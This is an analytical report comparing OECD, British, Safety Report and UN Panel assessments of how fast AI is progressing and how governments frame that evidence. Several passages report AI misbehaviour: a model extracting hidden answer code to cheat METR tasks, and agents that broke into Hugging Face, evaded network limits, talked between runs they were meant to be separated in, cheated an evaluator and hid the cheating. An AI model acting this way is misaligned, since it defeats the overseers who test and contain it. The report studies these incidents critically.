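The three scenarios with continued growth were only about an hour apart at this stage, so the OECD could not have expected to distinguish them after the first year. But the latest measurement is about five times higher than the fastest of them. Starting the projection in August 2025, the date of GPT-5's horizon, would raise the fastest path to only 11 hours. In the 15 months from that date, the horizon grew from 137 minutes to 40 hours, which is about 4.1 doublings, or one every 3.6 months.

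If the horizon kept doubling at that rate, it would pass the 2030 figure for Progress Slows early in 2027 and the one for Progress Continues around the start of 2028, but nobody knows whether the rate will hold. For software, Progress Slows would now come true only if progress nearly stopped, because 40 hours is already more than two thirds of the 57 hours that scenario gives for 2030.

The week-long figure is rough. METR warned earlier in the year that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks, so the test differs somewhat from the one GPT-5 took. But even if the figure is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true horizon would be about 17 hours, which is still above every scenario.

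Cheating by models is a newer difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how its staff treated the model's attempts to cheat. They had caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It is unclear whether a correct answer obtained this way should count as a success, because extracting the code clearly takes skill, but the time horizon is supposed to measure whether the model can do the task.

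These measurements rule out Progress Stalls as the OECD describes it for software, but not a later plateau. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop at a much higher level than the 2025 systems in their scenario. They thought progress might slow in 2026, when training in reasoning used up the available compute, but no such slowdown has appeared in the horizon.

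### Work that is harder to check

The measurements are much less informative about the rest of the nine abilities. Most of the dramatic progress of 2026 came in mathematics and software, where answers are easiest to check. The best models can now manage long tasks, which counts against the argument that this progress resembles the narrow-tool variant and that AI isn't becoming generally capable. That variant does include systems for proving theorems, but tools of this kind can't manage long tasks.

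METR's newer tests suggest that AI models' judgement is improving from a low level. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests of AI, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Such a change is hard to convert into a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

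Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader objection using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. Naam estimates that the best models of September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest.

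The gap is real, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its staff give them than on METR's original tasks. But it is probably smaller than Naam calculates. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on a general index of benchmarks rather than measuring it. Hobbs and colleagues note that 80% horizons are usually five to ten times shorter than 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of a working week would suggest an 80% horizon of four to eight hours, which is 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

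Some of the remaining gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the jobs that staff give an AI system couldn't be done as described, perhaps because a file was missing, no system could reach 80% success.

Naam's argument affects the OECD scenarios' descriptions of what AI can do more than their dates. In the Progress Continues scenario, AI does a month of professional work from broad directions. The METR trend shows that AI is on course to do clearly defined tasks of that length well before 2030. It could take considerably longer before AI can do them in a real office, where instructions are vague and much of the relevant information is unwritten.

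### Is progress accelerating?

Making six years of progress in two years would require a threefold acceleration. The doubling time of the software horizon has fallen from seven months to 3.6 months, which is about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, six years of progress at the old pace would take a little over three years.

METR found a similar figure using a different method. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. The figure covers only one company and one index, and other causes, such as more compute, could also have contributed.

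Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it lists the kinds of evidence that are missing. Even the complete evidence was open to several interpretations.

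Neither measure reaches the threefold acceleration in the forecast, but both are well above what Progress Continues assumes. The software trend also fits Progress Accelerates well. Doubling every 3.6 months for 56 months gives between 15 and 16 doublings, about as many as the OECD's accelerating path, even without further acceleration. The evidence can't yet support the rest of that scenario, in which AI also reaches human level in creativity, social interaction and continual learning.

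### The British government's scenarios

Four months after the OECD paper, the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offered officials a different set of scenarios. It replaced those the office had drawn up in 2023 with contributions from more than 70 experts. The office worked on the new scenarios with the AI Security Institute and Britain's science and technology department.

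The office groups five scenarios under three paths for AI capability:

| Capability in 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Few organisations adopt AI, and security measures contain most harm |
| | Open Frontier | Adoption is widespread, many jobs go, and security measures struggle |
| Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
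| | Transformation Economy | AI replaces people in most tasks, and much of the profit goes abroad |
| Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | The economy grows strongly, but AI systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks |

None of these scenarios has AI progress stalling. The office states that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and it expects some gains even if research slows sharply, because companies will find new ways to use the models they have. Its confidence was reasonable because it had later evidence than the OECD, including METR's 12-hour measurement from February.

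The office notes that the horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2024. To reach 12 hours in 23 months, it had to double roughly every three months. That rate probably exaggerates the speed of progress, because the first few doublings were in the range below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

Like the OECD, the office gives no likelihoods. Its capability paths are also vaguer than the OECD's, because people could easily disagree about whether AI has met the standard of "most humans at most cognitive tasks". The OECD's figures in hours and days were too low, but they were specific enough for readers to find that out within a year.

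The British scenarios are more helpful for planning because they include five other uncertainties: who controls the best models, how secure those models are, how widely people use them, what happens to jobs and how far countries co-operate. They assume the British government takes no action, so that officials can test a policy against each scenario. AI progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, but a department that expected slower progress to mean fewer job losses would be right only in Slow Burn.

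## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In 2025 the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports to all 193 UN members, whereas the OECD and the British government represent a minority of the world's countries. The panel's 40 experts review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish an annual report and shorter "thematic briefs" on urgent subjects. These publications, like the International AI Safety Report, are not supposed to include policy recommendations.

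An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the Panel, and governments took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, a technology agreement they adopted in 2024. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created the Panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss how to manage AI. The Panel presents its annual report there so that delegates can start from the same evidence. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027.

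The resolution limits the Panel to non-military AI. The first Safety Report also left out autonomous weapons, so a government that wants an international review of AI in warfare needs another source.

### How the UN chose the members

The UN had more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Its digital office and two of its agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed them, and Guterres recommended 40. The 40 come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve three-year terms as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government.

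The table sorts the members into the UN's five regional groups.

| Regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and Australia) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Nineteen of the 40 members come from countries outside the OECD. The Western group still has far more than its share by number of countries, with 15 places for about 30 countries, while Africa has eight for 54. This imbalance is defensible for a scientific body because AI research is concentrated in rich countries.

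The Assembly approved the whole list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The United States requested a vote on the appointments, although it had let the resolution pass without one six months earlier. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading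 state-owned bank.

The members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore leads both global assessments.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than a week before the Geneva meeting. The members had first met in March, so they had about three months to write it, during which they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report covers seven domains in about 40 pages.

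| Domain | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | AI is improving quickly, and methods for testing it are not keeping up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for one task bring measurable gains where people and services are ready to use them |
| The economy | The potential gains are large, but nobody knows who will receive them |
| Security, systems and the environment | AI helps attackers, is itself a target, and uses growing amounts of energy and water |
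| Human rights, information and democracy | Governments should look at how systems persuade and monitor people, as well as at individual pieces of content |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves few of the world's languages well, and people use companion chatbots without good evidence that they are safe |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few people measure whether they work |

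The next table lists the main indicators.

| Type | Indicator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Humanity's Last Exam, best score | 45%, up from 8% in 16 months |
| | PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | About 95%, up from 36% in 2023 |
| | FrontierMath, first three tiers | 88%, up from 19% in January 2025 |
| | Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks | Rising 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before |
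| | METR's task horizon | Doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with 6.6 before |
| | Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 83.1%, up from 22.6% in a year |
| Economic | People using conversational AI each week | Over 1 billion |
| | Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | United States 75%, China 15% |
| | Notable AI models released in 2025 | United States 59, China 35, elsewhere 13 |
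| | Investment by five large US technology companies | $770 billion projected for 2026, up from about $150 billion in 2023 |
| | Yearly revenue of leading AI developers | Over $70 billion, up from about $2 billion in 2023 |
| Harm | Children in 11 developing countries with images turned into sexualised deepfakes | 1.2 million (estimate) |
| | AI-generated child abuse images and videos assessed by the Internet Watch Foundation in 2025 | Over 8,000 |
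| | Deepfakes of public figures, July 2023 to July 2024 | 82, in 38 countries |
| | Attempts to hijack AI coding agents that succeeded | Up to 84% |
| | Harmful replies from chatbots used for mental health | 9% of interactions |

The Panel's capability figures are more recent than those in the second Safety Report. The FrontierMath score had already passed the 75% that forecasts in that report gave for 2030. But the Panel also repeats older results, such as the comparison of AI agents with human researchers on two-hour and eight-hour tasks, which the first Safety Report used 18 months earlier. The Panel warns that such results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

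Most of the harm figures are counts of detected cases. The count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year is certainly lower than the number that existed. The 84% is a worst case from a test, so it doesn't measure how often criminals hijack coding agents in practice.

The economic forecasts vary widely. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero. The Panel uses a survey of economists and other experts as a reference point for this range, but describes the result inconsistently. The main text gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, while a footnote gives it as total productivity growth. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI, the footnote's version implies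 that AI contributes only 0.4 percentage points.

The report shows other signs of haste. In the executive summary, the Panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, but in the chapter on the economy it gives a figure of roughly 60%, for the United States only and starting in 1940. The Panel also states that 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, but earlier it makes a similar claim only about deepfake pornography. Neither slip changes a conclusion, but officials should check numbers in the original studies before repeating them.

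### Subjects the Safety Report leaves out

Because Bengio's team limited the second Safety Report to emerging risks, the Panel's report covers several subjects more fully, including language. AI works well in only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, although over 1,000 others have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure to be included. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An error like that could kill a patient, but an average score across languages would hide it.

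The Panel's report treats child safety as a separate topic. The Safety Report covers some of the same abuse under criminal uses of AI-generated content, but the Panel adds AI toys, companion chatbots and children's rights to information and education. The Panel also treats privacy, discrimination and access to justice as human rights questions. It cites a study of 37 countries that found language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, probably because state-controlled news had entered the models' training data.

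The Panel says much less about the environment. It lists energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste but gives no figures for them, explaining that there is no standard way to measure these effects across the whole life of an AI system. But published estimates exist for data centres' electricity use, and a range would have been more useful to an energy minister than the statement that demand is growing.

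The Panel also covers benefits, which neither Safety Report does in any depth. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause, and thousands avoided blindness because clinics could then treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than those without AI, and those with an AI tutor that gave hints did 127% better. But students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later assessment, so the practice results alone would have been misleading.

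### How the Panel expresses confidence and disagreement

The members describe the report as "a broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The Panel's report has no scale for rating confidence in its findings. The UN's climate scientists attach terms such as "high confidence" to individual findings, under published rules. Readers of the Panel's report have to rely on words like "may" and "likely", which different authors can use differently. The Panel does list, at the end of the report, seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, biological weapons and whether AI regulation works.

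The Panel records disagreement most clearly in the economics chapter, where it reports that experts disagree mainly about how labour markets will absorb AI, and much less about whether AI will advance. Disagreement is hardest to find in the passages on loss of control, where the Panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act and records no dissenting view. Experts in the first Safety Report were deeply divided on this question, so it would be surprising if the Panel's 40 members, who come from many fields, all agreed.

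In February, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules. The July report describes how often the members met but not how they settled disputes.

The co-chairs were blunter than the report, which describes AI's gains as conditional on good policy. Ressa warned that on the present path humanity "will fail to realize the gains" AI promises, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

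### The September statement on escaped agents

Less than two weeks after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. The brief describes how, between May and July, agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. No person directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and other research.

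The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's main conclusion is that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will be able to control more capable ones. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two explanations for the breach. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". The second, which worries the Panel more, is that the way developers train agents can give them aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

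The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This is broader than the definition in the first Safety Report, which also required that there be no clear way to regain control. An agent that escapes its restrictions for three days before someone shuts it down could meet the Panel's definition but not the earlier one. An apparent increase in danger between the two assessments may therefore reflect the change in definition.

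The brief is an official finding of the Panel, not a personal statement by Bengio. UN officials do not review or approve the Panel's findings. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and may revise it. Readers can fairly attribute the conclusions to the Panel, but they cannot assume that all 40 members accept every part, because the press release does not include a vote or a count of the members who endorsed the text.

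Two days later, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council and called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. This went further than the Panel, which had made no recommendations and had only reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options. Journalists can easily confuse the two positions because Bengio presented both in the same week.

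Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a fault in the models, which presents a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and draws attention away from ordinary legal liability. The criticism is partly unfair, since the Panel did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the Panel gave more weight to the agents' goals, and the two explanations lead to different policies. If poor security was the main cause, existing law may be enough to make companies fix it, but if training produces agents that work around their safeguards, better security will help only as long as it can contain them.

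### The case for and against a second global assessment

Guterres argues that the Panel lets all countries take part in discussions of AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries), called for these countries to be fairly included in shaping how the world governs AI. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". The co-chairs presented the July report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the institute where Bengio is based.

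The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Only 29 countries nominated advisers to the second Safety Report. Governments have modest influence over the Panel. Each had one vote on a list of 40 names, and the Assembly can question the Panel up to twice a year. Governments cannot edit its findings, which protects the science but may disappoint governments that expected more say.

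Supporters can also point to the Panel's broad scope. Bengio has argued that the narrower Safety Report complements the UN's work, and the Panel's material on languages, children and farming supports his view. For example, a health minister in a poor country may learn more from reading about the Indian eye clinics than from a chapter on loss of control.

The obvious objection to the Panel is that it duplicates the Safety Report's work, although the UN's account of the February debate doesn't record any government raising this. The two assessments overlap heavily on frontier AI. Both use data from Epoch AI and METR, and both describe an "evidence dilemma". The Panel also cites the second Safety Report as a source for several of its claims, so agreement between the two about frontier risks is weak confirmation. The overlap also takes up the time of experts, who are scarce. It would make sense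 for the Panel to summarise the Safety Report on these subjects and concentrate on those the Safety Report leaves out.

The United States objects to the Panel on political grounds, arguing that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so the objection applies better to what its reports might lead to. Some passages do come close to advocacy, and the Panel, as a UN body, is not a neutral judge of whether the UN should do more. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI companies, governments and scientists, and suggests that a fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries.

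Tucker and colleagues separately criticize the Panel's "structural opacity", which the Panel could partly address by publishing its rules for handling disagreement. Ukraine's objection to the Russian member is harder to resolve, because any body that draws experts from rival powers will include people some governments distrust.

American opposition has not yet cut the Panel off from evidence. For its September brief, the Panel could use what OpenAI and Hugging Face, both American companies, had already disclosed. It would have less evidence if a company shared the details of an incident only with its own government. The Safety Report might have better access in that case, since most of the first edition's secretariat worked for Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models itself.

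## How mandates and consensus decide what is reported

The OECD, the Safety Report and the UN Panel could all draw on much the same research, yet they published very different numbers. This is partly because of who asked for each project, what they asked for and who could change the text.

| Publication | Who commissioned it | Who can change the text | Scope | Main indicators | Evidence cut-off | Published |
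|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | OECD staff, after comments from experts and delegates | AI policy in OECD members | 28 indicators combined into one score | Data for 2023 and 2024 | February 2026 |
| OECD incidents monitor | OECD | OECD staff, who set the rules for the software | Harm and possible harm in the news | Number of incidents and hazards | None; daily updates | Since November 2023 |
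| OECD AI Capability Indicators | OECD | OECD staff and experts, after peer review | Nine human abilities | Ratings from 1 to 5 | November 2024 | June 2025 |
| OECD scenarios for 2030 | OECD | The six authors, after comments from experts and delegates | The most capable AI systems | Ratings and task horizons | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| First Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley Park | The writers and Bengio | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benchmarks, training inputs, harm figures | 5 December 2024 | January 2025 |
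| Second Safety Report | Governments at Bletchley Park | The writers and Bengio | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benchmarks, task horizons, AI use | Before December 2025 | February 2026 |
| UN preliminary report | UN General Assembly | The Panel's 40 members | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Benchmarks, economic and harm figures | None stated; sources as late as June 2026 | July 2026 |

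None of these publications needed governments to agree on the wording. Delegates and nominees could comment, but staff or scientists made the final decisions. Governments had most of their influence earlier, when they chose the subject and the rules.

### Numbers with a country attached

In 2019 the OECD's members asked for indicators they could compare across countries, and the OECD.AI Index supplies them. The OECD discussed the Index's technical paper with national delegates in its working party on AI governance and its Digital Policy Committee. A delegate can ask why their country scores poorly on skills and report the answer to a minister.

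An index can easily compare countries by venture capital or research papers, but not by task horizon, which is one of the best measures of how fast AI is advancing. People in Canada and Greece can use the same models, so there is no Canadian or Greek horizon to compare. An analyst could credit each model to its developer's country, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so most of the OECD's 38 members would have no score.

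The OECD does rate AI's capabilities, but its education researchers produce the ratings, for a different purpose. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* names education, employment and the economy as the areas the ratings should inform. The researchers therefore chose nine abilities that people use at work. Hacking, which matters a great deal for safety, is not among them.

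Governments' priorities can also differ from those of other groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that in consultations for the UN's Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries to develop and use AI themselves) first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. If governments had written the UN Panel's report, it would probably have contained more about training and computing power and less about loss of control.

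### Risks outside the scope

The General Assembly's resolution limits the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to "the non-military domain". This excludes autonomous weapons, and the Panel concludes that it also excludes part of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The Panel can assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so.

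Governments are making decisions on these subjects anyway. Brookings reports that in June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Officials elsewhere who wanted to respond could not get an assessment from the UN Panel.

The exclusion was probably needed to reach agreement, since rival powers were unlikely to let outside experts review their weapons. It will be hard to reverse because only the Assembly can change the resolution. By contrast, Bengio's team itself chose to drop bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm from the second Safety Report, and could bring them back in the next edition.

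In both cases, a reader can easily take a gap in coverage as a sign that there is little to worry about. A finance ministry that used the second Safety Report to divide its budget among AI risks would give nothing to privacy, even though the report did not find that privacy mattered less than the risks it kept.

### Findings without thresholds

The Safety Report, the UN Panel and the OECD's Index team all avoid telling governments what to do, so they tend not to propose thresholds, or measured levels at which somebody should act. Bengio and colleagues describe the thresholds AI companies use in their safety frameworks, but the second Safety Report doesn't say how good at hacking a model has to be before a government should intervene. The OECD suggests that its capability ratings can clarify which levels "may trigger ethical or safety concerns", but it doesn't match particular concerns to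 particular levels.

A report that is barred from making recommendations can still include thresholds. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, also doesn't prescribe policy, but it estimates how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. It can do this without taking sides because governments had already adopted that temperature as a goal in the Paris Agreement.

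Governments have set no comparable goal for AI. Suppose they agreed that nobody should release a model that gives a novice more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Scientists could then estimate how close current models were to that limit without making a recommendation. Until governments choose a limit, any threshold scientists propose includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which they have good reason to leave to elected politicians.

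### Ranges that include everyone

Experts who disagree can usually agree on a range wide enough to include all their views. Suppose five experts predict when AI will be able to complete month-long software projects, and their answers are 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031 and 2040. A statement that all five can sign has to cover 2027 to 2040, while their median prediction is 2029. If a sixth expert predicts 2060, the range grows by 20 years but the median moves only to 2030.

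The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 resemble the signed statement because Hobbs and colleagues kept every outcome they could not rule out. The scenarios range from AI progress stalling at its 2025 level to AI that surpasses people at most or all cognitive work. The second Safety Report includes the same four possibilities, and the UN Panel's economic forecasts range from a tiny gain in productivity to a tenfold rise in output.

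A wide range is sometimes justified, and in October 2025 nobody could rule out a slowdown. But a range without probabilities gives one outlier's view the same weight as a view shared by 20 people. The OECD's range was also too narrow for 2026, despite being wide for 2030. A year into the projection, the software horizon was already about five times higher than in the fastest scenario.

### The OECD's most daring paper

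The scenarios are the boldest material the OECD has published on AI progress. One variant describes superintelligence by 2030, with AI better than people at every cognitive ability on the OECD's scales. The OECD released the scenarios in a working paper that presents the opinions of its six authors and, according to its first page, "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD".

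National delegations could still comment on the paper, and Hobbs and colleagues thank those of Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom for doing so. The format let governments influence the paper without having to defend it. It also meant that Hobbs and colleagues could describe superintelligence without persuading 38 countries that it was plausible.

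The disclaimer is standard for working papers, so little should be inferred from it. The OECD's capability ratings have a milder one. The OECD published their technical report under the responsibility of its Secretary-General, with a note that the arguments do not necessarily reflect members' official views. The second Safety Report and the UN Panel's report also have disclaimers. Of the OECD texts on AI discussed so far, the 2019 Recommendation most clearly represents governments' views, and it contains principles but no measurements.

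Disclaimers affect how officials can use the numbers. A civil servant can cite the Recommendation as something their own government has agreed to, but a colleague who dislikes the scenarios can dismiss them as the authors' opinions.

### Advice, committee review and line-by-line approval

Governments have much less control over the OECD.AI Observatory and the International AI Safety Report than over the IPCC's best-known documents, although critics often describe both projects as products of consensus among governments.

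The nominees on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel only give advice, which the writers use "where appropriate".

Committee review at the OECD gives national delegates more chances to intervene. They saw the Index's method and results five times, and the OECD depends on their governments for money and approval. OECD staff would probably hesitate to publish a method that several members disliked. The delegates' influence is hard to observe because it may work through what staff decide not to propose.

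Scientists write the long chapters of IPCC reports, then meet with government delegates, who must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers. The scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters. Governments also help choose the questions and review the drafts (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Approving the summaries has become harder as climate change has become more political.

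This procedure can remove information. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, governments cut charts showing emissions by country income group from a summary. The groupings had implications for who should do more to reduce emissions, and some governments objected. The charts stayed in the underlying report, which far fewer people read.

It is less clear whether approval makes the scientific findings themselves more cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists, including those who write for the IPCC, had tended to underestimate change more than exaggerate it. But they attributed this partly to scientists' own norms, such as restraint and scepticism. In 2007, for example, IPCC scientists left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of their projections of sea-level rise before any delegate could object, because the published research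 gave no good basis for a number.

Governments don't approve the AI projects' reports line by line, so they can't delete a chart they find awkward. But the projects' scientists may be just as cautious as the IPCC's. The second Safety Report included both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as possibilities, without diplomats asking for either.

### The cost of delay

Agreement takes time, and AI changes while experts discuss it. The OECD fixed its capability ratings in November 2024 and reused them in its scenarios 15 months later, in February 2026. If task horizons double every seven months, as the scenarios assume, the horizon grew in that time by a factor of:

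2^(15 ÷ 7) ≈ 4.4

The next table repeats the calculation for other publications. The UN Panel reports that the length of some software tasks has doubled every four to seven months, so the table uses both ends of that range.

| Publication | Age of evidence | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN preliminary report, July 2026 | About 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
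| Second Safety Report, February 2026 | About 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| OECD scenarios, February 2026 | 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| OECD capability ratings, June 2025 | 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| The same ratings in the scenarios, February 2026 | 15 months | 4.4 times | 13 times |
| The same ratings in December 2026 | 25 months | 12 times | 76 times |

The figure of 4.4 is probably too low. METR's measured horizon grew about 40-fold, from about 18 minutes in late 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. Even using the bottom of the confidence interval for the later figure, the growth was almost 18-fold. This growth applies to software tasks and doesn't translate directly into the OECD's levels. A system that can do tasks four times as long might earn a higher rating for problem solving but would still get the same one for handling objects.

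Negotiation between governments explains little of this lag, and a small team can cause as much delay as a large committee. The OECD took about seven months to publish the final ratings, then missed its own deadline for updating them.

The UN Panel has shown that 40 people from 37 countries can work quickly. It published its brief on escaped agents ten weeks after the Hugging Face breach ended. Oweke points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so some of the speed comes from less checking.

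The IPCC's assessment cycles last six to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. A six-year-old climate assessment is still useful because global temperature changes slowly. But if AI time horizons double every seven months, a horizon published at the start of a six-year cycle would be too low by a factor of about 1,250 by the end.

### Two reports with one chair

Bengio chaired the second Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, so comparing the two is a rough test of how much the mandate affects what is reported. The subjects they cover differ, closely following their mandates. The General Assembly asked for opportunities as well as risks, and the UN Panel wrote about eye clinics, school tutoring and neglected languages. The Safety Report team had limited itself to emerging risks and left out most of these subjects.

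The two groups treat frontier AI much more similarly. Both warn that models can recognise when they are being tested, that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, and that evidence may arrive too late for governments to act on it. This suggests that the mandate decides which subjects a report covers but has less effect on what experts write about those subjects.

The second Safety Report says progress could slow, plateau, continue or accelerate. By contrast, the UN Panel writes that if current trends continue, AI agents "will soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The Panel's conditional forecast is more useful to officials because it singles out one trend and describes where it leads.

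Any of several differences besides the mandate could explain the UN Panel's firmer tone. The Panel had about six more months of evidence, and AI improved a great deal in that time. It wrote around 40 pages in three months, while Bengio's team spent about a year, including planning, on a text more than three times as long. The Panel also has a second chair, Maria Ressa, and most of its members did not work on the Safety Report.

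The similarities are also hard to interpret. Two of the UN Panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the second Safety Report, so some of the agreement may come from the same people.

### The missing American nominee

The first Safety Report's advisory panel included an official from the US Commerce Department. The second edition lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to add their country's name to the final version.

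The reason is uncertain. The Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The government may have objected to something in the text, but a general retreat from international bodies seems more likely. The United States left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, weeks before the Report came out. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech at the Paris summit, as Axios (2025) reported. Nine days after the Report's publication, the United States also voted against appointing the UN Panel, before the Panel had written anything.

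There is no clear sign that the American withdrawal changed the Report's content. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, as did OpenAI, which was not listed as a reviewer of the first edition. The largest change between the editions was the narrower scope, which Bengio attributes to consultation. American comments may have altered particular sentences, but outsiders can't check because the drafts are not public.

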